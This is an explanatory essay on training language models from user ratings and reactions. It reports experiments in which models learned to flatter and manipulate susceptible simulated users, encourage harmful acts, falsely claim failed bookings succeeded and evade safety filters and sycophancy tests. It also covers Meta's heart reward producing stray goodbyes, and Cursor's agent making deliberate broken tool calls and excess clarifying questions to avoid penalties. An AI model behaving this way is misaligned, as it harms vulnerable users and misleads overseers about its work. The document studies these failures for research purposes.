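The same study tested how often a reward model and crowdworkers prefer a persuasive endorsement of a misconception to a correct answer. For each of 266 misconceptions, the researchers generated 4,096 endorsements and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred these endorsements to a bare "I don't think that's right" in 95% of cases. It usually preferred a correction that came with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the endorsement 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the misconceptions and weren't allowed to look anything up,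 so when they chose wrongly, it was probably because they found the argument convincing, not because it flattered their beliefs.

More recent work finds that the preference for agreement is weak overall and depends on who is judging. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade answers from three datasets on a seven-step scale, from strong challenge to explicit validation. The model also judged whether the user's claim was valid. Each margin in the last two rows of the table is the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

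| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Crowdworkers, as if the request were theirs | Users of a public website | Annotators in five countries |
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Preferred answer was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Wins for the more agreeable answer, ignoring ties | 58.8% | 58.9% | 52.5% |
| Margin when a factual claim was valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
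| Margin when a moral or interpersonal claim was invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement appears in cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that these cases can still cause trouble, because a reward model may learn from them that agreement is good in general.

The last row is more worrying for chat products. When Chatbot Arena users were wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter, they strongly favoured answers that validated them, while annotators in the other two datasets barely favoured such answers or slightly disfavoured them. This fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that agreement wins more often when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but doesn't confirm it, because the datasets also differ in their topics and in the models that wrote the answers. Arena users can also leave without voting,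 so the Arena figures may contain some selection bias.

### From paid participants to volunteers

The retraining example from earlier gives a sense of what preferences of this size could do. The Bradley–Terry formula turns a win rate of 59% into a difference in scores of

$$\ln\frac{0.59}{0.41} \approx 0.36.$$

Suppose again that 20% of answers are agreeable and that $\beta$ is 1. One round of training on that gap raises the share to 26%, and four rounds without a fixed reference model raise it to about half. With the 52.5% win rate from Community Alignment, the gap is 0.1, and the share reaches only 22% after one round and 27% after four. Preference alone can therefore produce a large or small shift, depending on whom the developer asks. Both calculations count agreement with users who were right, and both assume that the gap stays the same. The experiments with extra flattery suggest that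 it would shrink or reverse once agreement became conspicuous.

Volunteers who rate their own conversations may prefer agreement more or less strongly than paid participants do, because they care about the outcome, which could make criticism more painful or accuracy more valuable. Cheng and colleagues found a smaller preference for agreement when people discussed their own conflicts than when they imagined someone else's, but the first group had a long conversation and the second read a single reply. Users who dislike how a product responds may also have stopped using it before they could rate it.

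Whether people rate an agreeable assistant higher in a survey depends on which quality they are asked about. When Ibrahim and colleagues had 391 people rate either an agreeable or a neutral assistant, the agreeable one scored clearly higher for emotional support and making people feel validated. There was no significant difference for practical advice or new perspectives. A thumbs-up button doesn't specify a quality, so a user who felt comforted and a user who got good advice send the developer the same signal.

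Paid participants also have to rate when they have no strong feelings, whereas volunteers can skip rating. A win rate of 59% corresponds to odds of about 1.4 to 1 in favour of agreement, and selection among volunteers could exaggerate, cancel or reverse that preference. These experiments can't show which happens, because there is no data on who would have rated without being asked.

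## Training experiments with simulated users

A modest preference for agreement isn't enough to predict how far a model would go to win approval. To find out, researchers have to train a model on approval and see what it learns. Doing this with real users who are struggling with drugs or gambling would be expensive and ethically doubtful, so researchers have mostly used a second language model to play the users.

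### The training cycle

Later work builds on an experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter Meta model that had already gone through safety training and rarely behaved badly in the situations they planned to use. In each round, the model held one- or two-turn conversations with simulated users, and a second language model rated its answers from 1 to 10 as the user would. Out of every 160 conversations, the ten rated highest became thumbs-up examples and the ten rated lowest became thumbs-down examples. The team trained the model on those 20, used the updated version for the next round, and continued until ratings stopped rising.

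The training method was Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, or KTO, named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. It suits thumbs data because it needs only a good or bad label for each answer, not a comparison between two answers to the same prompt. It also needs no separate reward model. For each answer, KTO measures how much more probable the model makes it than a reference copy does:

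$$s \;=\; \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;-\; z.$$

Here $z$ estimates how far the model has moved from the reference overall. Training raises $s$ for answers with a thumbs-up and lowers it for answers with a thumbs-down. This effect weakens once an answer's $s$ has moved far in the right direction, so training concentrates on the answers whose $s$ hasn't.

Seven-eighths of the conversations never enter training, so selection is part of the design. Williams and colleagues chose the extremes because language models proved very bad at playing a user who rates only occasionally. This selection resembles the habits of people who rate only when they feel strongly. But the team didn't train a model on all 160 conversations for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much the selection contributed.

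The procedure chooses extremes from among conversations with different openings, so a conversation may get a thumbs-up partly because its user was easy to please. Choosing extremes can also overrepresent a small group of users. If 2% of users produce conversations that always fall at one extreme or the other, keeping an eighth of the conversations raises that group's share of the training data to 16%.

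### What the model learned

In the therapy setting, users described a harmful habit and wanted encouragement. One was a pharmacist with a gambling problem who was considering taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and advised keeping a close eye on the inventory so nobody would notice. The rating model rated replies like this highly because its instructions described what the user wanted to hear. In conversations about overspending, for example, the user wanted the chatbot to "affirm their decision to overspend".

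The political setting was similar. Users were liberal, conservative, socialist or alt-right, and preferred answers that matched their ideology. The model already agreed with them a good deal before training, and afterwards it agreed with even the most extreme views.

In the booking setting, users wanted a flight, a hotel room or a ticket, not flattery. The booking tool always failed, but only the model could see the error message, and users disliked hearing about errors. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to keep asking for details as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Like the Claude users who adopted false beliefs, these users gave their ratings before they could notice the harm.

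In the setting about risky choices, the model could earn higher ratings by changing what simulated users did. The users were considering something risky, such as smoking or neglecting their medication. Another language model estimated how likely they were to go ahead, and the simulation used that estimate to determine whether they did. Users who took the risk reported enjoying it, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users took the harmful action far more often.

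The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme with further training. This surprised Williams and colleagues, because the method can reinforce only answers the model produces, and the best-rated behaviour often contradicted the model's safety training. They concluded that small differences between harmless answers were enough to steer training towards harmful ones. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. So did models trained only to imitate the best-rated conversations, though more slowly and less reliably.

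None of this required an unrepresentative group of raters, because every simulated user in these experiments gave feedback that the model could exploit.

### When only 2% of users are susceptible

Real people seeking help with an addiction often want someone to talk them out of it, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users. Those they call "gameable" gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, and the model received notes describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The others preferred responsible advice, and their notes described them as independent.

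Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour while treating the other 98% appropriately. It treated the susceptible users almost as badly as it did when they made up a much larger share of users.

The formula for one round of reinforcement learning suggests why their share matters so little. It gives the best policy for each prompt separately, regardless of how common the prompt is. The notes are part of the prompt, so the model doesn't have to compromise between the two groups as long as it has enough examples to tell them apart. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the team argues that the number of such examples probably matters more than their share. They point out that a language model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up less than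 5% of its training data.

An average over all users can hide the damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives harmful advice in 1% of conversations before training. Afterwards it gives harmful advice to 80% of susceptible users and still to 1% of the rest. The overall rate is then

$$0.02 \times 80\% + 0.98 \times 1\% \approx 2.6\%.$$

The model now harms most of the people in one group, but a rise from 1% to 2.6% could be mistaken for a slight decline in quality. The change would be even harder to see in ratings. If susceptible users' average rating rose from 4 to 9 out of 10 and nobody else's changed, the overall average would rise by 0.1. A random sample of 100 conversations would include two susceptible users on average, and would have a 13% chance of including none.

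A developer could detect the problem by looking at each group's results separately, but would have to know which groups to compare. In one variant, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the others. The model learned to target users who liked red, and learned it faster than when the notes described susceptible users as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that a safety-trained model may be more careful with someone described as gullible, and so take longer to learn that harmful answers earn high ratings.

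The model could also tell the groups of users apart without notes. When their opening messages differed only subtly, it struggled to do so in a single answer but succeeded over two. In another variant, half the users were susceptible and all the opening messages were identical, so the model had to identify the susceptible users during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with them. It also mistakenly behaved harmfully in 20% of conversations with the other users, whose own ratings would have discouraged this behavior.

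Annotators are harder for a model to target than users are. The model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only the tricks that work on annotators in general. When a user rates the answer, the model has that user's own messages to work from, and often a memory of earlier conversations.

A small group can also influence the answers that everyone gets. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small volume of malicious feedback from ordinary users is enough to make a model spread false information.

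### Remedies and their side effects

Williams and colleagues first tried to keep the model safe by mixing in examples from two public safety datasets, including HH-RLHF. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, they reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. One possible reason is that general examples of good conduct don't contradict a rule that applies only to certain users in certain situations.

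The team then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a simple instruction to flag harm, a long list of principles, and a five-point harm score with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the flagged conversations as thumbs-down examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting, and in some, much of the harm remained.

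The filter failed for two different reasons. In therapy and politics, the judge recognised most of the harmful conversations, but the model learned from the conversations that passed. In an invented example, a user wants a drink after work. One answer sympathises and another recommends a walk. Both are harmless and pass the filter, but the sympathetic one gets the higher rating. The next model sympathises more, its most indulgent acceptable answers again get the highest ratings, and eventually the model recommends the drink. By the end of training in the therapy setting, the judge was rejecting nearly every conversation.

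Shapira and colleagues expect sycophancy to grow when agreeable answers are over-represented among high-scoring ones, which can still happen after a filter removes the worst answers. The blog post concludes that removing every harmful example from the training data may not be enough if acceptable but slightly worse answers consistently get higher ratings than slightly better ones.

In the booking and risky-choice settings, the judge often missed the harm. Its instructions for bookings stated that users couldn't see the tool's messages and that hiding an error was deceptive. The judge rejected false claims that a booking had been made, and the model stopped making them. The model instead talked users out of booking, which the judge tended to accept. Users would eventually have discovered a false booking, but someone who decides against a trip may never learn that the tool failed.

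### Tests that barely moved

A developer might try to catch such a model by testing it before release. Williams and colleagues gave their trained models two standard tests of sycophancy. In one, the user suggests an answer to a quiz question. In the other, the user asks for feedback on a poem, argument or solution after saying that they wrote it or liked it. A third test measured how often the models completed sentences with toxic text.

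Scores on these measures often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on susceptible users. When only 2% of therapy users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. The model that learned to encourage risky choices scored as less sycophantic after training. Mixing in safety data improved the therapy model's scores considerably but did little to improve its behaviour with users, which made the problem harder to detect.

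The quiz questions contain nothing to suggest that the user is susceptible, which probably explains much of this. The learned behaviour extended beyond the exact situations used in training, since the model trained on risky choices also lied about bookings. Under the blog post, a reader asked whether adding information about susceptible users would improve the tests. The reply was that this would probably catch some of the harmful behaviour but not all of it. It would also require knowing which information to include. Testing on conversations like those used in training is more promising when the harm is obvious, but outside evaluators don't usually have those conversations.

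The model's written reasoning was also unreliable. When the team told the model to work through its motives in private notes before answering, it usually wrote that the harmful advice was good for the user. In one extreme test, the prompt stated that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill this user, yet only one of 20 answers advised against taking it. The team had never trained the model on such notes, so its new habits had carried over to them without direct reward. Other research has found that written reasoning may not reflect what determines an answer, so the notes can't establish that the model intended to manipulate anyone.

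### How much depends on the design

Williams and colleagues wrote instructions that made simulated users reward harmful answers, and the model then gave harmful answers. They acknowledge that in real use, booking tools don't always fail and risky choices don't reliably lead to better ratings. They aimed to show that training on approval can produce manipulation, and the experiment doesn't estimate how often it does.

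They reply that, given the 2% result, most users don't need to behave like the simulated ones. It is enough for a few to enjoy validation, rate before the consequences arrive, or be unable to see everything the assistant does. Such a small group could still supply many ratings. In a hypothetical product with 10 million conversations a day, of which users rate 1%, a group of 2% who rate as often as everyone else would supply 2,000 ratings a day.

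The reply is less convincing about how clear the signal would be with real users. The simulated users rewarded harmful responses consistently, and in most versions something in the prompt identified them. Real susceptible users may be harder to recognise and may sometimes rate bad advice poorly. The main experiments also used user approval as the only reward, whereas developers usually combine it with scores for accuracy and safety. The study is therefore strong evidence that training on approval can teach a model to find and exploit a small group of users, but weak evidence that any particular product does so.

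*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) studies retraining on harmless material. In one experiment, the model keeps updating on feedback from simulated users who praise its answers or ask for clear and practical explanations, and accept refusals without complaint. Their feedback doesn't favor harmful answers, so any deterioration would have to come from the retraining itself. Williams and colleagues' design can't separate that cause from users' preferences.

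### Larger models and a different training method

Even the largest Gemma model was small compared with commercial assistants, and a more capable model might either resist such training or exploit it better. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) found both outcomes in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in adapted versions of the therapy, risky-choice and political settings. Half of the simulated users were susceptible, and the researchers measured how much more harmful encouragement or political agreement those users received than the others.

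Larger models targeted susceptible users less in therapy, but more in risky choices and politics. The rank correlation between model size and targeting was −0.84 for therapy, +0.81 for risky choices and +0.72 for politics. The political result is less secure, because it weakened considerably when the researchers left out individual models.

To explain the reversal, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the risky-choice setting step by step until it resembled therapy. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and greater targeting. The pattern came close to the one in therapy only after the researchers also described vulnerable users explicitly and removed differences in writing style. Larger models seem to respond more carefully to an explicit warning that a user is vulnerable, but they are also better at noticing when a message seeks approval. Users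 of a general chat assistant rarely say that they are easily led, so the ability to notice approval-seeking may matter more there.

Safety training still offered some protection. In the therapy setting, two mid-sized models without it became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while mid-sized chat models showed little or no targeting. But a model's behaviour before training with simulated users was a poor guide to its behaviour afterwards. Three models from one family started with no measurable targeting and ended with very different levels of it.

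Most safety tests given before training were also poor predictors, except for a sycophancy test. Models that scored as less sycophantic targeted users less in the risky-choice setting (correlation −0.87), but the test had no significant predictive value in the therapy setting. A standard test may therefore help a developer choose which model to train, even though similar tests failed to reveal what Williams and colleagues' models had learned.

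Eshuijs and colleagues also replaced KTO with GRPO, a method that generates several answers to the same prompt (here, five) and reinforces those that score above the others. They argue that this makes safety training more protective. A model that almost never encourages smoking is unlikely to do so in any of the five answers, so it has little chance to learn that encouragement is rewarded. By contrast, choosing the best ten conversations out of 160 can pick up a rare harmful answer and make it a prominent training example. If they are right, a developer who trains only on the conversations that drew the strongest reactions takes a greater risk than one who compares ordinary answers. But they trained only with GRPO, so they haven't compared the two methods on the same models.

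Their analysis of the ratings also suggests that a model can win approval without doing harm. Susceptible users disliked warnings and refusals, but in both advice settings they gave higher ratings to answers that asked them questions. A model could therefore please them without endorsing their plans, and the larger models in the therapy setting often did.

### Simulated users compared with real ones

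*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) cites growing evidence that training with simulated users is promising, including work in which language models reproduced aspects of human thinking. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated users can stand in for real ones by running the same experiment with real people and with simulated versions of them.

The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 68,371 ratings that 1,500 people had given to various models' answers in an earlier study. They then invited 530 of the same people back two years later to compare models without knowing which was which. Participants preferred the model trained on the ratings to the original, but the trained model was also more sycophantic, wordier and more likely to seek a relationship with the user.

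This increase in sycophancy is much milder than encouragement to steal medication, but real people's preferences were enough to cause it. The participants rated the answers as part of a study, so the result didn't depend on which conversations they felt like rating. The training also used other models' answers and didn't repeat the cycle, which rules out a feedback loop.

Kirk and colleagues trained another version that learned each person's preferences separately. On average, people liked it only slightly more than the version trained on everyone's pooled ratings. That suggests a model gains little approval by tailoring itself to individuals in ordinary conversations, but the average could hide a large gain for a small group, such as 2% of the 530 people, or about ten.

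When GPT-4o played the participants, using their profiles, it ranked the models in roughly the same order as the real people did. It was much worse at predicting individual judgements, matching people's choices far less consistently than people matched their own. The simulated users also chose different topics, resembled one another far more than real users did, and were more easily swayed by an answer's position on the screen. Williams and colleagues' simulated users may also have been too uniform. Uniform users give more consistent feedback than real people, which probably makes it easier for a model to learn and exploit a weakness.

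## Live training on user reactions at Meta and Cursor

Meta and Cursor have both trained deployed models on the reactions of real users, who are more varied and less predictable than simulated ones. Meta used the hearts that people chose to leave on its assistant's answers. Cursor uses what programmers do with the code its models write, so its users supply training data without deciding to rate anything. Measures of user approval improved at both companies, but both also found their models scoring well in ways that did not help users.

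### A reward for hearts

Han and colleagues considered hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down as signals for Meta AI, a general-purpose assistant. They preferred hearts because a heart is clearly positive and had the strongest positive correlation with users returning. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, but Meta AI had so many users that this was still enough to train on.

The team trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using a reward model that counted every answer without a heart as a negative example. The versions differed only in the weight on the heart reward, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. During training, the model wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the one that scored highest, with a penalty for straying from the original model. Training ran for about 10,000 steps, so even a slight quirk in the scores could influence the result many times.

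Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The first row of the table comes from that live test.

| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average score from the heart reward model | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
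| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

The first version received hearts on about 0.1% of prompts, or 1,000 per million. The second received about 1,097 per million and the third about 1,280. With the paper's margins of error, the estimated increase over the first version ranges from 1% to 19% for the second and from 19% to 37% for the third. These margins assume that prompts are independent, but one user can send many prompts, and some people leave hearts habitually. If that doubled the variance, the second version's 9.7% increase would no longer be statistically significant, though the third version's 28% increase still would be.

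Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% at the lower heart-reward weight and 16% at the higher one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero, but the helpfulness model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts a difference in scores into a win rate. If the gap were the same on every prompt, annotators would prefer the version without a heart reward to the lower-weight version in about 52% of comparisons and to the higher-weight version in about 56%, so the loss at the higher weight is moderate.

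The most visible change was that answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length barely changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, which had already attracted many hearts and had supplied much of the training signal.

### How the timing of hearts became a habit

Meta's assistant learned to end conversations because people often left heart reactions at the end. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The end of the conversation had prompted both the farewell and the heart, but the reward model captured only the correlation between them. It gave farewells high scores, and training made them more common.

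Goodbyes then turned up where they made no sense. In one of the paper's examples, a user greets the assistant, and the higher-scoring reply says that it was nice chatting and wishes the user a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the version with the highest heart weight said goodbye over and over. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without the heart reward. A question invites another message, so it rarely appears where people leave hearts.

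Farewells themselves account for little of the 28% increase, and the warmer tone probably contributed more. Even if saying "bye" doubled an answer's chance of a heart, raising the share of such answers from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the number of hearts.

Shorter conversations may also have raised the rate of hearts, because the live test counted hearts per message. In an invented example, users leave one heart in every 100 conversations of ten messages, which is 0.1% of messages. If the assistant wraps up after eight messages and users leave just as many hearts, the rate rises by 25%, to 0.125%.

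The timing of users' reactions is enough to explain this habit, without any liking for goodbyes or repeated retraining. Users reacted at the end of conversations, so the reward model learned to score the style of endings as quality. All three versions were trained on data from a single round of collection, so reactions from their own users hadn't yet been used in training. Another round could have strengthened the habit, because an assistant that ends conversations sooner produces more final messages for people to put hearts on.

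Han and colleagues dealt with the problem mainly by limiting the weight on hearts. At a weight of 0.1 they saw no repetitive goodbyes, and they describe that version as free of visible reward hacking. Yet its answers used "bye" nearly three times as often as those of the version without the heart reward, and both versions asked fewer follow-up questions than before. For future work, they suggest a stricter rule that counts hearts only when an answer already scores well for helpfulness. A goodbye would then earn a reward when the user was leaving but not in reply to a greeting.

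The heart reward model penalized valid refusals, but the effect of this penalty is harder to detect in the results. Safety violations rose by a little over one percentage point in both versions trained for hearts, and wrongful refusals fell slightly, as one would expect if training had made the assistant more reluctant to refuse. But tripling the weight on hearts didn't increase violations further, so the separate safety reward may have prevented most of the effect.

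### Testing Meta's case for user ratings

Han and colleagues argue that annotators follow researchers' rules, whereas heart reactions come from the product's intended users. But hearts appear on 0.1% of messages, mostly in a few kinds of conversation, so they may not represent those users either.

Another team at Meta, Nie and colleagues, used annotators' comparisons as the main reward when training the company's AI characters. They concluded that models of user reactions were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, and used two such models only to help rank candidate answers. They had also tried a model that predicted heart reactions, but didn't keep it.

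Their reasons closely match what happened with hearts. Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but gave one to the concrete answer that followed, so the reward model learned to favour wordy answers over questions. Users also tended to react at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common. The models also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had sounded earlier and too little to the quality of the latest answer.

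In a small comparison by Nie and colleagues, the model that predicted thumbs-up and the one trained on annotators' choices mostly rated the same versions of the assistant as better. Their evidence therefore doesn't show that annotators and users want very different things. The results may have been similar because these annotators judged how engaging an answer was, which is close to what the product's users wanted. The two groups could differ more for an assistant that gives medical or legal information.

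Annotators' judgements don't prevent reward hacking either. A reward model trained on user traffic scored the twelfth version of Meta's characters higher than the previous version in 70.7% of comparisons, but one trained on internal conversations did so in only 43.7%. In the live test, the team's measure of how deeply people engaged fell by 2.9%, and the new version used far more emojis. Annotators' comparisons were the main source of reward, so user reactions alone can't explain this failure. The team now aims to keep such win rates below 65%.

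Meta's second argument is that hearts correlate with retention. Users whose rate of giving hearts on their first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in their second week, after adjustment for how many messages they sent and how often they generated images. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher.

Ten percentage points is an enormous difference when the average heart rate is 0.1%. The version with the highest heart weight raised that rate by only 0.028 points. Even if hearts caused people to return, and the relationship held for such small changes, the odds of returning would be multiplied by

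$$1.08^{\,0.028/10} \approx 1.0002.$$

If half of all users normally returned, that would bring back about one more user in 20,000.

The correlation between hearts and retention may not be causal. People who already like an assistant are more likely both to leave hearts and to come back, and a warmer goodbye could get a heart from them without affecting whether they return. The live test could have addressed this by comparing retention between the three versions, but its published results concern hearts. Thumbs-down reactions were negatively correlated with retention, about as strongly as hearts were positively correlated with it, and a reward based only on hearts leaves out that information.

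The third argument is that the reward model can predict how users will react. Han and colleagues had it score ten earlier versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the average scores with changes in how often users reacted with a heart in live tests. The correlation was 0.95. Ten versions is a small sample, but even a cautious estimate would put the correlation at about 0.8.

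But Meta hadn't trained any of those ten versions directly for hearts. A reward model can be accurate about ordinary answers and still fail on answers that training has tailored to it, so the versions trained for hearts are a harder test. The reward model's average scores for those versions rose by 18% and 33%, while their live heart rates rose by 9.7% and 28%, less than predicted. The predictions lie within the margins of error, though, so its scores may still have predicted hearts well.

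A reward model can predict hearts accurately without leading to better answers. The version that won the most hearts was also the least helpful and said goodbye the most. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model was poor at telling factual from non-factual answers and mainly captured a positive tone. They recommend using it for release decisions only alongside separate checks for helpfulness, factuality and safety.

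They also tested whether a model can learn to compare answers from labels on single answers. From each pair in a public dataset of annotators' choices, they kept one answer at random and labelled it by whether annotators had preferred it. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at choosing between two answers than one trained on the full pairs. This result supports using single labels, but because choosing answers at random removes selection bias, it doesn't show that a model can learn equally well when users decide which answers to label.

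### Accepted suggestions in Cursor's Tab

In a discussion summarised by ZenML, a software company, members of Cursor's team noted that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings overrepresent people who use such buttons and may not show whether a task succeeded. As alternatives, they discussed measuring whether users accept an edit, keep the code, switch to another model or leave the product.

The first of these is the basis for training Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. The programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key or rejects it by carrying on without it. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is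 $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The model therefore maximizes its reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on follow-on suggestions elsewhere in the code.

After each update, the existing data comes from an older model, so Cursor has to release the new version and collect reactions to it before the next step. This took between one and a half and two hours when the team described the system.

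The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both changes are relative, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01), and the gain came from interrupting people less. In a hypothetical case where the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 25% of them, accepted suggestions would rise from 250 to 253 and rejected ones would fall from 750 to 537.

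Tab gets a response to every suggestion it displays, including those that users find merely adequate. This removes the main selection problem with hearts, where reactions from a tiny minority have to represent everyone. But the model's output now determines which cases get a response. If it shows nothing, the programmer can't indicate that a suggestion would have been welcome. Training relies on some randomness in the model's output, so it will occasionally make a doubtful suggestion and learn from the response. If it almost never makes suggestions in some kind of code, it will be slow to learn that users would accept them there.

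Acceptance is also an incomplete measure of usefulness. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that GitHub originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate for Copilot, a rival to Cursor, but that focusing heavily on this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub also began counting how many accepted characters remained in the code. Its newer model increased that number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. However, an early version trained with reinforcement learning tended to write longer completions padded with comments, so GitHub penalised unnecessary comments.

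### Composer's unscored failures

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, takes on larger jobs than Tab. It reads files, runs commands and edits code across a project. Cursor trains it mostly in simulated coding environments, then continues with what it calls real-time reinforcement learning. In each five-hour cycle, according to Jackson and colleagues, Cursor turns billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from users' sessions into rewards, updates the model and runs a set of tests on it.

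In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often. Response delay fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no margins of error or starting rates, so the size of these improvements is uncertain. For example, if the changes are relative and 10% of sessions drew a complaint before, about 9.7% would afterwards. Some users may also have complained less because the model was faster. Cursor derives rewards from users' responses and from edits, so better results on such measures show that training worked as designed, but not that the code improved in ways the rewards miss.

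Two of Composer's habits came from gaps in how Cursor scored it. Composer has to call tools to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so such a call could never earn a negative reward. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail.

A model can learn this without anything like a plan. When ordinary attempts at hard tasks failed, training made those attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, other responses became more likely, including broken calls, which training never penalised.

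Discarding cases with broken calls could distort the results. Suppose an agent gets 100 tasks. It has a 90% chance of completing each of the 60 easy ones and a 20% chance of completing each of the 40 hard ones. If it attempts them all, it completes 62 on average. If it instead makes a broken call on every hard task and Cursor discards those cases, the remaining data contains an average of 54 successes in 60 tasks. The measured success rate rises from 62% to 90%, but users get eight fewer tasks done.

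The error has the same form as the one in an average of voluntary ratings. The covariance between being scored and succeeding (0.216), divided by the share of tasks that get a score (0.6), gives an overestimate of 36 percentage points, the difference between 90% and the true 54%. The model's own behaviour determines which cases are recorded in this example, rather than displeased or delighted users as in a chat product, and training encourages the model to leave out the failures. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

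Composer also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower the reward, while a question in place of an edit could not. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't discourage further questions once the request was clear. Jackson and colleagues say the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if they hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward.

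Training made Meta's assistant ask fewer questions and Cursor's agent ask more. Meta's users rarely put hearts on questions, and a response without a heart counted as a negative example. At Cursor, the agent could avoid the penalty for a bad edit by asking a question instead. Much of the difference came from how each company scored responses that users hadn't judged, so neither result shows how many questions users wanted.

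Tab's reward also lets the model avoid a penalty by suggesting nothing, as Cursor intended. A programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing, but one who has asked Composer for a change still needs it.

### Whether real users expose the tricks

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training in a live product gives a model more ways to hack its reward than a simulation does, because it can exploit any flaw in how the company collects data or turns it into rewards. But they argue that real users also make cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, while people using a live product are trying to finish their work and will object if it doesn't get done. The company can then treat each trick as a bug report and use it to improve its training.

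There is good evidence that simulations and tests miss things that real use reveals. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, says the model can sometimes tell that it is in a simulated environment and behaves differently there. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a coding agent had succeeded. The models trained only on benchmark tasks did no better than chance at predicting whether real users would keep the agent's code.

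Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) makes a similar case for learning from users in *The Verification Horizon*, calling them the most faithful judges of a coding agent because they know what they wanted. The team reports that training on user feedback improved results on five internal benchmarks, including a gain of 13.3 percentage points on one of them. But the team also argues that any measurable stand-in for what people want becomes less reliable as a model trains against it, so developers have to keep revising their rewards.

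Cursor's argument holds only if the reward captures what users truly want, a condition that Jackson and colleagues state themselves. Both of Composer's tricks worked because the reward didn't. Users may well have been annoyed by the broken tool calls, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so their annoyance couldn't correct the model. The company found the excessive clarifying questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code. Real users made it possible to discover both problems, but engineers still had to look for them and change the scoring.

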